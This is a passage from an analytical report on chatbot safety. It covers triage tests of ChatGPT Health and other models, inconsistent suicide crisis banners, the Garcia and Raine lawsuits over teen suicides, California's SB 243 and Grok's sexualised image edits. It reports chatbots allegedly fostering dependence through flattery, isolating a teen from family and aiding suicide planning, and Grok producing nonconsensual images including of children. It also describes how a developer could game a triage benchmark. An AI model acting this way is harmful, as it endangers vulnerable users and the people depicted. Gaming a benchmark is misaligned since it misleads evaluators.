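The failures in the suicide tests are harder to dismiss. When a user describes suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a link to the American crisis line. The researchers wrote messages from seven patients with such thoughts, again with and without medical findings, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. One man who named a method got the banner in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when his message also included normal blood results, although his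 risk was the same. Every reply still advised him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable.

The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses for the three patients who named a method, and in 23 of 32 for a patient who had suicidal thoughts every day but named no method. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", since a specific plan usually means more immediate danger. This may overstate the finding, because the contrast depends largely on one patient. The researchers told the journal's reviewers that they had found no systematic link between the banner and severity.

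The evidence that the safeguard is erratic is much stronger, and that alone is a serious fault in a product that people may turn to in a crisis. Families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. But the patients in this study were fictional, so it cannot show that the missing banners harmed anyone.

### From a test result to a number of patients

Multiplying the 52% by 40 million users would be a mistake, because ChatGPT Health was still open to only a limited number of people. Mount Sinai's press release says that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health, but Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) gives the same figure as the number who ask ChatGPT as a whole about health.

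Estimating the number of missed emergencies requires knowing the share of users who are having one, which outsiders do not know. Multiplying 52% by 40 million gives about 21 million missed emergencies a day, but this would be wrong even if the user count were right, because it treats every question about a diet or an insurance plan as an emergency. If 1 in 10,000 users were having an emergency and the system missed 8% of emergencies, it would miss 320 a day. If the share were 1 in 1,000 and the system missed 52%, it would miss 20,800 a day. The study does not rule out either of these invented combinations.

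A missed emergency harms patients only if they follow the advice and would otherwise have sought help sooner. One of the journal's reviewers thought people in a real emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. The researchers answered that some would still consult one, because the service is free and available at all hours. Medical Economics reports that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, when the alternative may be to wait until morning.

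Real conversations could also go worse than the test. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a trial that randomly assigned people to use either a language model or their usual sources of advice. The model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but its accuracy fell sharply when members of the public supplied the information. Some left out important details or misunderstood the reply, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single word. Carefully written vignettes remove these problems, so the true rate of bad advice may be higher or lower than the measured rate.

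### OpenAI's objection and the Macquarie replication

OpenAI objected to the study's method. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the study had it give a verdict after a single message. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports a similar objection, that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT.

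Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney examined part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran two studies on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in their region.

One study tested five models on 17 new cases, presenting each case both as an exam-style question that required a letter answer and as an ordinary message from a patient. The models were right 64% of the time in the exam format and 70% of the time with ordinary messages. The most striking result came from a separate test of an asthma case, which kept the content the same and changed only whether the model had to pick a letter or could reply in its own words. The study ran each version 25 times.

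When they had to pick a lettered answer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 6 times. All three recommended it 25 times out of 25 in free text, so they could recognise the emergency even though they often picked the wrong letter. Anthropic's two Claude models got every answer right in both formats.

The forced letter did not always have this effect. The group also gave two models the original Mount Sinai prompts for the asthma and diabetes patients, with the forced letter but without test results. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 32 responses, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16. A different description of the same illnesses had put the models in the opposite order. Other people's remarks also affected Claude Opus, which sent the diabetic patient to the emergency department in 8 of 8 responses without a remark and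 in 1 of 8 with one.

The other study, by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, was a closer replication. They gave all 60 Mount Sinai vignettes to six models, using only the version in which the patient is a white man and mentions no obstacles or outside opinions. They compared four formats with the same medical content. For the patient-style formats, an AI model rewrote each vignette in everyday language, and a physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced.

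| Format | Advice within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, forced letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 81% | 35% |
| Patient-style message, free-text answer | 79% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, forced letter | 84% | 21% |

In the closer replication, letting models answer patients in their own words made the results slightly worse, although it had helped in the study of 17 cases. An earlier version of the paper, based only on that study, had attributed triage failures to the test format and "not model capability". After the replication, the group withdrew this as a general claim and changed the title.

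The third row of the table appears to confirm the Mount Sinai finding, but the number doesn't reflect the models' full replies. A typical reply to the diabetic patient without test results said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his blood sugar and ketones immediately and see someone that day. It told him to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. Two AI models graded the replies under instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions. They mostly classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours", which counts as under-triage. When the six models were asked to answer with a letter for the same patient, they chose the emergency department every time.

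Part of the gap between 50% and 21% therefore comes from fitting conditional advice into four categories. Some of it may also come from changes in the advice itself, because the models wrote a new answer for each format, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. A patient who reads "get seen today" could lose hours that a direct instruction to go to hospital would have saved.

The two teams also disagree about the right answer. In the asthma case without test results, the six models rarely chose the emergency department in any format. The three Mount Sinai physicians, citing guidelines, thought that a man who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler must go there at once. The physician on the Macquarie team did not agree. All four physicians helped write the papers in dispute, so neither side offers an independent opinion. The asthma patient accounts for 28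 of the 33 missed emergencies, so most of the headline figure depends on who is right about him.

The replication does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. Its six models did not include gpt-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, which ChatGPT Health ran on at the time of the Mount Sinai tests. The fairest comparison uses the four emergency prompts that both teams ran in the same form. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four, and the other models had a miss rate of 17%, but four answers are too few to tell whether ChatGPT Health was worse. The replication does show that 52% is not a general failure rate for AI models.

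Both teams stopped after the model's first reply, so neither tested the kind of conversation OpenAI says it designed the product for. This matters because, when models could answer freely, about 60% of their replies gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% included a question for the patient.

### One test for three developers' models

Patients also could not learn from the Mount Sinai study whether another company's chatbot would have been safer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 on the same 150 questions about breathing problems. A third of the questions were low-risk, a third moderate-risk and a third high-risk, meaning the patient needed emergency care immediately.

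Two thirds of the questions came from public patient enquiries and the rest from clinicians. A panel of five clinicians set the acceptable answers before testing began. The models replied in free text through their ordinary websites, and two lung specialists scored the replies without knowing which model had written them. When a reply contained several conditional recommendations, the specialists scored the one that fitted the symptoms in the question.

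| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage, all 150 questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, 50 high-risk questions | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Major safety error, all 150 questions | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

This evaluation is comparable and much broader, with 50 emergencies instead of four vignettes, but its numbers are still small. The models under-triaged 4, 8 and 11 of the high-risk questions respectively. For triage, the researchers tested only whether the three models differed as a group, so the gap between any two is uncertain. They also asked every question twice, in separate conversations, and found that all three models occasionally gave contradictory answers.

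The fall from 52% to 8% does not show that OpenAI made progress. ChatGPT-5.5 is a different model from the one behind ChatGPT Health in January, and the two studies used different emergencies and different scoring. Any of these differences could explain the fall. Xiao and colleagues also did not allow follow-up questions, so OpenAI's objection to the Mount Sinai study applies to their study too.

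A patient could reasonably use these results to choose between the chatbots for questions about breathing. But the results do not establish whether missing 4 emergencies in 50 is good enough, because nobody has set a limit for missed emergencies. Xiao and colleagues concluded that none of the three chatbots should decide on its own whether a patient needs emergency care. The results were also soon out of date, because testing ended on 15 July and by 23 July OpenAI was offering paying customers a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

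### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says its models have become better at recognising urgent cases. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, with physicians who wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access. A separate panel of physicians rated the model's replies higher and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to refer patients than the physicians who wrote replies.

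That evidence is relevant and includes a human comparison, which the independent triage tests lack. But OpenAI chose the questions and the criteria, and gives no under-triage rate for emergencies in its announcement. The company also reports that the share of health replies flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but does not give the starting share. A fall of 71% could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.029%, which would leave very different numbers of faulty replies across the billions of health messages that OpenAI handles each week.

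On 23 July, OpenAI began opening Health to all adult users in the United States, including free users. It also began letting ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation if the user agrees. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), people in the trial had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space. An outside team that tested only that space would have missed most of the health advice that even these early users received.

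OpenAI says physicians tested the new version extensively before release, but its announcement again gives no figure for missed emergencies and does not mention a retest on the public Mount Sinai vignettes. The company had told journalists in March that it was still working on safety before a wider launch. It did not have to show outsiders that it had fixed the asthma case or the crisis banner before launching. Ramaswamy and colleagues had suggested that consumer health AI should need a safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do.

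### What an official test would fix in place

Without an agreed protocol, a critic can cite 52% and a developer can cite 17%, and both figures are real results. This is a good argument for a common external standard, but the same studies also show that a regulator could easily choose a bad one.

If a health regulator had adopted the Mount Sinai protocol in spring 2026 and allowed at most 10% under-triage, a developer could have passed by correcting its model's handling of asthma and ketoacidosis, because the test would have contained only two emergency patients. The developer could also have trained the model to pick a more urgent option whenever a user asked for a letter, without changing the advice it gives in ordinary conversation. A model that asks sensible questions before giving advice would have gained nothing, because the protocol doesn't allow questions. If the limit covered only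 under-triage, a model that sent everybody to hospital would have had a perfect score.

The instructions can even change which company's model scores higher. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared a plain format with one that added a long instruction to reason like an experienced clinician and choose one of four levels of care. With the instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant improved from 74% to 90% on the patient-style messages, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81% to 67%. The group ran the instruction only once per case, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a regulator would need to know about such reversals before writing either format into law.

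An unofficial test is easier to correct than one written into regulation. Mount Sinai published its vignettes and the system's responses, and within months another team had found weaknesses in the method. But waiting for a perfect protocol is also risky, because more than 300 million people now ask ChatGPT health questions every week. A regulator could reduce the risks of both delay and a flawed standard by first requiring developers to publish their results on a provisional test, and setting a pass mark only once different teams get similar results from it.

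Fraile Navarro and colleagues make several proposals for a better test. Researchers should report results for more than one wording and answer format, and say how often the graders disagreed. They should also consider patients who have test results separately from those who have only symptoms. Most importantly, the model should be able to ask questions before it gives its final advice. The researchers would write the patient's answers in advance, so that every model could get the same facts by asking. Such a test would show whether follow-up questions lead ChatGPT to send the man with asthma to hospital, as OpenAI implied they might when it defended its product.

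## Chatbots and users at risk of suicide: what the lawsuits allege and show

The triage tests used fictional patients. Most of the evidence that chatbots have harmed people at risk of suicide comes from lawsuits in which families describe real deaths and rely on private chat records. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California couple sued over ChatGPT. Garcia was settled and Raine has not gone to trial, so no court has decided whether a chatbot caused either death.

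### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14, and died by suicide ten months later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she alleged his mental health declined severely soon after he started using the app, and that the app manipulated users with characters that posed as real people and as lovers. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) adds that he was already struggling when a character based on *Game of Thrones* allegedly encouraged him to take his own life.

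Many of Garcia's complaints were about the app's design more than any particular message. The app did not verify ages, and it offered characters labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". In testimony to the US Senate, she also objected to a memory feature that she said captures a psychiatric profile of children (Garcia, 2025).

The suit pointed to Google's decision in 2021 not to launch a chatbot built by the founders, who later left to start their own company. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into the chatbot's words. Garcia argued that Google therefore knew the product was defective. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that the judge had not yet seen what either company did afterwards to correct the problem. The warning proves much less if they fixed it.

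Character Technologies based its main defence on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. In its motion to dismiss, which AEI quotes, the company said that courts had consistently thrown out claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech said to have led a minor to suicide. It also argued that its users have a right to receive what the characters write. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company's other defence was that product liability law does not apply to software because software is not a tangible good.

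### Is a chatbot a product?

In an ordinary negligence claim, a family has to show that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, the company can be liable even if it took care, but the family has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods such as cars and ladders, and have refused to apply it to ideas, such as the plot of a book.

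In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about faults in how the app was built, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" it conveys. Under this distinction, the app would be a product in a claim about a missing age check, but not in one about a character's opinion on death. Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output is speech. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others go ahead.

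Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what it writes. He also thinks it is plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory.

Conway's distinction works for some features. A court can order a company to check users' ages or add a report button without reading any conversations, although Goldman believes compulsory age checks are unconstitutional. The distinction works much less well for a chatbot that is too affectionate or too ready to agree, because those faults exist only in the words it produces. Many of the allegations against ChatGPT concern faults of this kind.

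Conway's ruling also let Garcia argue that Google had made a component of the app, much as a brake manufacturer supplies a part for a car. Goldman warns that by this reasoning, any company that licenses a language model could be strictly liable for whatever its customers build with it.

The ruling carries limited weight outside the case. At this early stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would give her a legal claim. Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death. Other courts need not follow the ruling, and the parties settled before an appeal court had reviewed it.

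They announced the settlement in January 2026, together with settlements of similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask her to reopen the case. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the terms do not appear in any of the court documents.

### Raine v. OpenAI

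Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death.

The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used. They say its memory, human-like manner and readiness to agree made him dependent on it, and that OpenAI was able to recognise the danger. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

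They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week in May 2024 so that it could launch GPT-4o ahead of a Google product. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they added that OpenAI had weakened its written rules for the model by replacing an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to stay in the conversation. OpenAI might defend this change on clinical grounds, since an abrupt refusal can leave a distressed person feeling rejected. A trial could establish whether OpenAI tested the new rule's effect.

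In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also relied on its terms of use, which bar minors from using the service without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI argued that if the harm could be attributed to any cause, it was partly due to his "misuse" of the product.

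Both sides draw their numbers from the same conversations. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. But a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so this total does not separate encouragement from help. OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is also limited, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next. A fair assessment would need clinicians to read the whole record without knowing which side had hired them.

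The defence based on the terms of use is weaker as a safety argument than it may be as a legal one. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and that some users were suicidal. A safety case has to cover the setting in which a system is actually used, and that setting included these people even if the terms prohibited their use.

### Where the ChatGPT cases stand

San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, joined the Raine case with eleven other suits against OpenAI under one judge. OpenAI supported the move, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until the judicial system had assigned that judge, and barred new challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Conway ruled on whether Character.AI is a product in response to such a challenge.

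The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the suits. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Only two involve minors, so even a perfect age check could not have prevented most of these deaths. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote the petition for coordination, so it is a partisan account. They say that all eight plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of selling ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails", and they blame features such as its constant availability and flattery for psychological dependence.

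In the most recent reported step in the coordinated cases, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). MLex also reports that the litigation now targets Microsoft as well. This is an early stage for a case filed a year before. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing families, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

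Daily Journal reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while the California state cases proceed. He reasoned that a duty to warn depends on the risks the company knew about, and that those risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The federal and state courts could therefore reach different conclusions about what OpenAI should have tested.

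### More than a million users in distress each week

Individual lawsuits give no idea of how many users are at risk. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that gives:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

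JURIST describes these as users who "discuss suicide", which is too broad. OpenAI was trying to count only people who appeared to be at risk themselves, not, for example, a student writing an essay about suicide prevention.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. If its detection method wrongly flagged even one ordinary user in a thousand, it would add about 800,000 people to the total. The method would also miss people who hide their intentions. The weekly figure cannot be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. The estimate is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since changed its models and safeguards.

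Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show whether ChatGPT had caused or worsened that distress. Many people already have suicidal thoughts when they turn to it, as they do when they see a doctor, and counting a doctor's suicidal patients would not measure the harm the doctor does. In the formula for expected harm, the 1.2 million is the exposure, and the calculation still needs the share of these users who receive a dangerous reply and the share of those who come to harm because of it.

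OpenAI published something close to the first of these. It tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, against 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% cannot be applied to the 1.2 million to conclude that ChatGPT gives 108,000 dangerous replies a week. OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones should be lower, and a reply that breaks its guidelines may be clumsy without being dangerous. OpenAI also wrote the guidelines and ran the test, so the improvement does not show how ChatGPT compares with its rivals.

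### Tests of several chatbots

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' responses with clinicians' judgments of risk in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, a study led by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide on a five-level scale of how much danger a direct answer could create. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times each and recorded whether the chatbot answered it directly.

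ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered questions from the highest risk level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those from the lowest. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish among the levels in between. At the same level of risk, the odds of a direct answer were about twice as high for Claude as for ChatGPT, while Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

The study shows that outsiders can run the same test on rival products and find large differences between them. These results do not rank the chatbots by safety, because Gemini often declined even harmless factual questions, and a worried parent who asks about warning signs needs an answer.

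Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) tested a much wider range of products in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*. They sent 29 chatbots scripted messages, based on a questionnaire that clinicians use, to simulate a user whose risk of suicide was rising. No chatbot met their full criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a relaxed version, and the other fourteen were inadequate, often because they didn't give emergency contact details. The criteria were strict, but giving a correct emergency number is a modest requirement for an app that people use for emotional support.

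Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies. Scripted messages also miss the problem that the Raine case has made prominent. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. A test that stops after one reply would pass a chatbot that correctly offers a helpline at the first mention of suicide but gives a harmful answer many messages later.

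Shared tests are available to developers. AILuminate, the benchmark that outsiders have run on several leading models, includes suicide and self-harm among its twelve hazard categories, but it too scores replies to individual prompts. Spring Health, an American mental-health company, has published VERA-MH, in which one AI model plays users at different levels of risk and another scores the whole conversation against criteria written with clinicians. These simulated conversations are closer to how people use chatbots, but far shorter than the months of contact the lawsuits describe. No rule requires every developer to run either test, and neither has an official pass mark for suicide-related conversations.

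### Did the chatbots cause the deaths?

These cases are stronger evidence than most entries in an incident database because the chat records can show what the system wrote, when it wrote it and how the user replied. If a chatbot discourages a teenager from confiding in a parent and he then does not, it is at least plausible that the chatbot influenced him.

The records cannot show what would have happened without the chatbots. Suicide usually has several causes, and both Setzer and Raine reportedly had difficulties that the chatbots had not caused. A jury must therefore decide whether the product was more likely than not a substantial factor in one death. It could reasonably find that ChatGPT was such a factor in Raine's death, but that verdict would not show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides overall.

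Chatbots have so many users that some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year. Many of them would have talked to ChatGPT about how they felt. So a dozen lawsuits, or even several hundred, could arise whether the product increased the risk, reduced it or made no difference. The content of the conversations distinguishes the Raine case from a coincidence.

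There is also evidence of benefit. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty said that it had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. Their accounts deserve as much attention as the families' accounts, but, like the lawsuits, the study had no comparison group. The survey also excludes anyone who died, and the lawsuits exclude anyone whom a chatbot helped.

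Randomised trials avoid this problem, though none has been large enough to measure deaths. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Therabot group. Clinical researchers designed Therabot and monitored its conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how a general-purpose chatbot affects a teenager who uses it alone.

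Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Everyone had access to ChatGPT, so the trial could not compare using it with using no chatbot.

Together, this evidence supports the conclusion that chatbots have sometimes responded dangerously to people at risk, and that in particular cases this may well have contributed to a death. The net effect on suicide is unknown, but a developer does not need to know it to fix a dangerous response, just as a drug company has to correct a contaminated batch even if the drug saves lives overall.

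### What lawsuits can achieve

The families sued after the harm was done, and for a death a court can at most award compensation. Lawsuits can still protect other users if they lead companies to change their products. After the first suits, Character.AI introduced parental controls and later stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. OpenAI added parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Both companies also faced heavy press coverage and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, so it is unclear how much of the change the lawsuits caused.

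Litigation can also reveal how a company tested its product. In discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the Raines' lawyers can demand test results, launch schedules and internal warnings that no outside evaluator would normally see. These could confirm or refute the allegation about the single week of testing. But the public may never see them. Courts often keep such documents confidential, and a settlement usually ends the process before a trial makes them public, as happened in Garcia. Discovery also burdens families. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for a list of attendees at their son's memorial.

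Courts may gradually define what counts as reasonable testing. Under one of California's two tests for a defective design, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible. In a chatbot case, the jury might ask whether the company could have ended a conversation after repeated warnings, what that would have cost, and whether other users would have lost valuable support. Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability discourages AI systems that do more good than harm. This test partly addresses his concern because it requires the jury to consider a system's benefits.

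Still, a standard built from verdicts would develop slowly and in pieces. One jury might require a chatbot to end a dangerous conversation, and another might blame a company for abandoning a suicidal user. Neither verdict would give developers a pass mark to test against before launch.

Liability also depends on the defendant being able to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and cited high development costs.

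In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it was seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer on those terms gets the app without responsibility for most earlier harms, and people with claims against the old company must share whatever it has left with its other creditors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million, and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the winning bid was in cash. The two sales would bring in about $45 million in cash, less than the reported debt.

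Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the Garcia family and the others received their money before the bankruptcy. Google was also a defendant and can afford to pay. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, notes that Google paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought the founders back. A family harmed by a small developer without such a partner might recover very little.

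The sale still needs the court's approval, and state regulators are objecting. A hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character Technologies says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 and has committed to keeping its safety standards. The app would otherwise continue with its existing models and about 21 million accounts. No outside body has to test the app again before the new owner takes over.

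### California's companion chatbot law

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and imposes duties that apply before anyone is harmed. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but exempts some bots, including those that only provide customer service. Character.AI clearly fits that definition. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT may too, because the definition depends on what a system can do and many people use ChatGPT for company.

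As signed in October 2025, the law requires operators to do the following:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
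- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This could make some cases easier than Garcia's, because a claimant could point to a missing protocol without persuading a judge that a chatbot is a product. The claimant would still have to show that the violation caused an injury.

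SB 243 applies the same duties to every operator, unlike the developers' own frameworks, but it does not set a minimum success rate for their protocols. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared inconsistently in the Mount Sinai tests. Under the law, two companies could publish almost identical protocols even if one chatbot missed 2% of users at risk and the other missed 40%. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular third-party audits, which might have exposed such a difference, but legislators removed that requirement.

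From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service. Suppose one company reports 50,000 referrals and a rival reports 200,000. The rival might have more users, more users in distress, a better detector, or a detector that reacts to harmless remarks. Neither total would include the people whom both systems missed. To compare the two, the state would also need the number of users and an independent test of how often each chatbot recognises someone at risk. Legislators dropped another provision that would have helped by requiring operators to count how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide.

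## Grok's image editing: harm to people who never used the system

Over about two weeks in the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X had Grok turn photographs of real people, mostly women but also children, into sexualised images, which it posted in public. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. The people pictured had not agreed to this, and they could become targets without ever having used Grok. A jury in a suicide case has to decide what would have happened without the chatbot, which is far easier to determine for Grok's images.

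### The spread and the restrictions

In late December 2025, Musk announced that users could have Grok edit images on X with one click. Interest surged on 31 December, when he shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

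On 9 January, X limited Grok's image replies to paying users. Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, called it an insult for Grok to "still allow this if you're willing to pay for it", according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. Five days later, X said that nobody could use Grok's account to show real people in revealing clothing any more. Conger and colleagues found that the account then did not respond to most such requests. But the restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

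Later checks kept finding failures. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described the problem in June. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reports that in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

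### How many images?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre, a campaigning non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The researchers also used AI to find images of children, checked by eye that the person was clearly under 18, and counted 101, or 0.5%. Scaling these results up gave an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

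Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate, because a sample of 20,000 estimates the 65% share to within one percentage point. Errors by the AI tool matter more. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images it flagged, was 95%. That score is consistent with a true total between about 2.7 and 3.3 million, depending on whether the tool flagged too many images or too few. The estimate for children depends on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

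The centre also used a broad definition. It counted any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, even if the person was invented. The researchers did not have the users' requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many images showed real people, whether those people had consented, or whether the original was already sexual. The number of victims behind the estimated three million images is therefore unknown.

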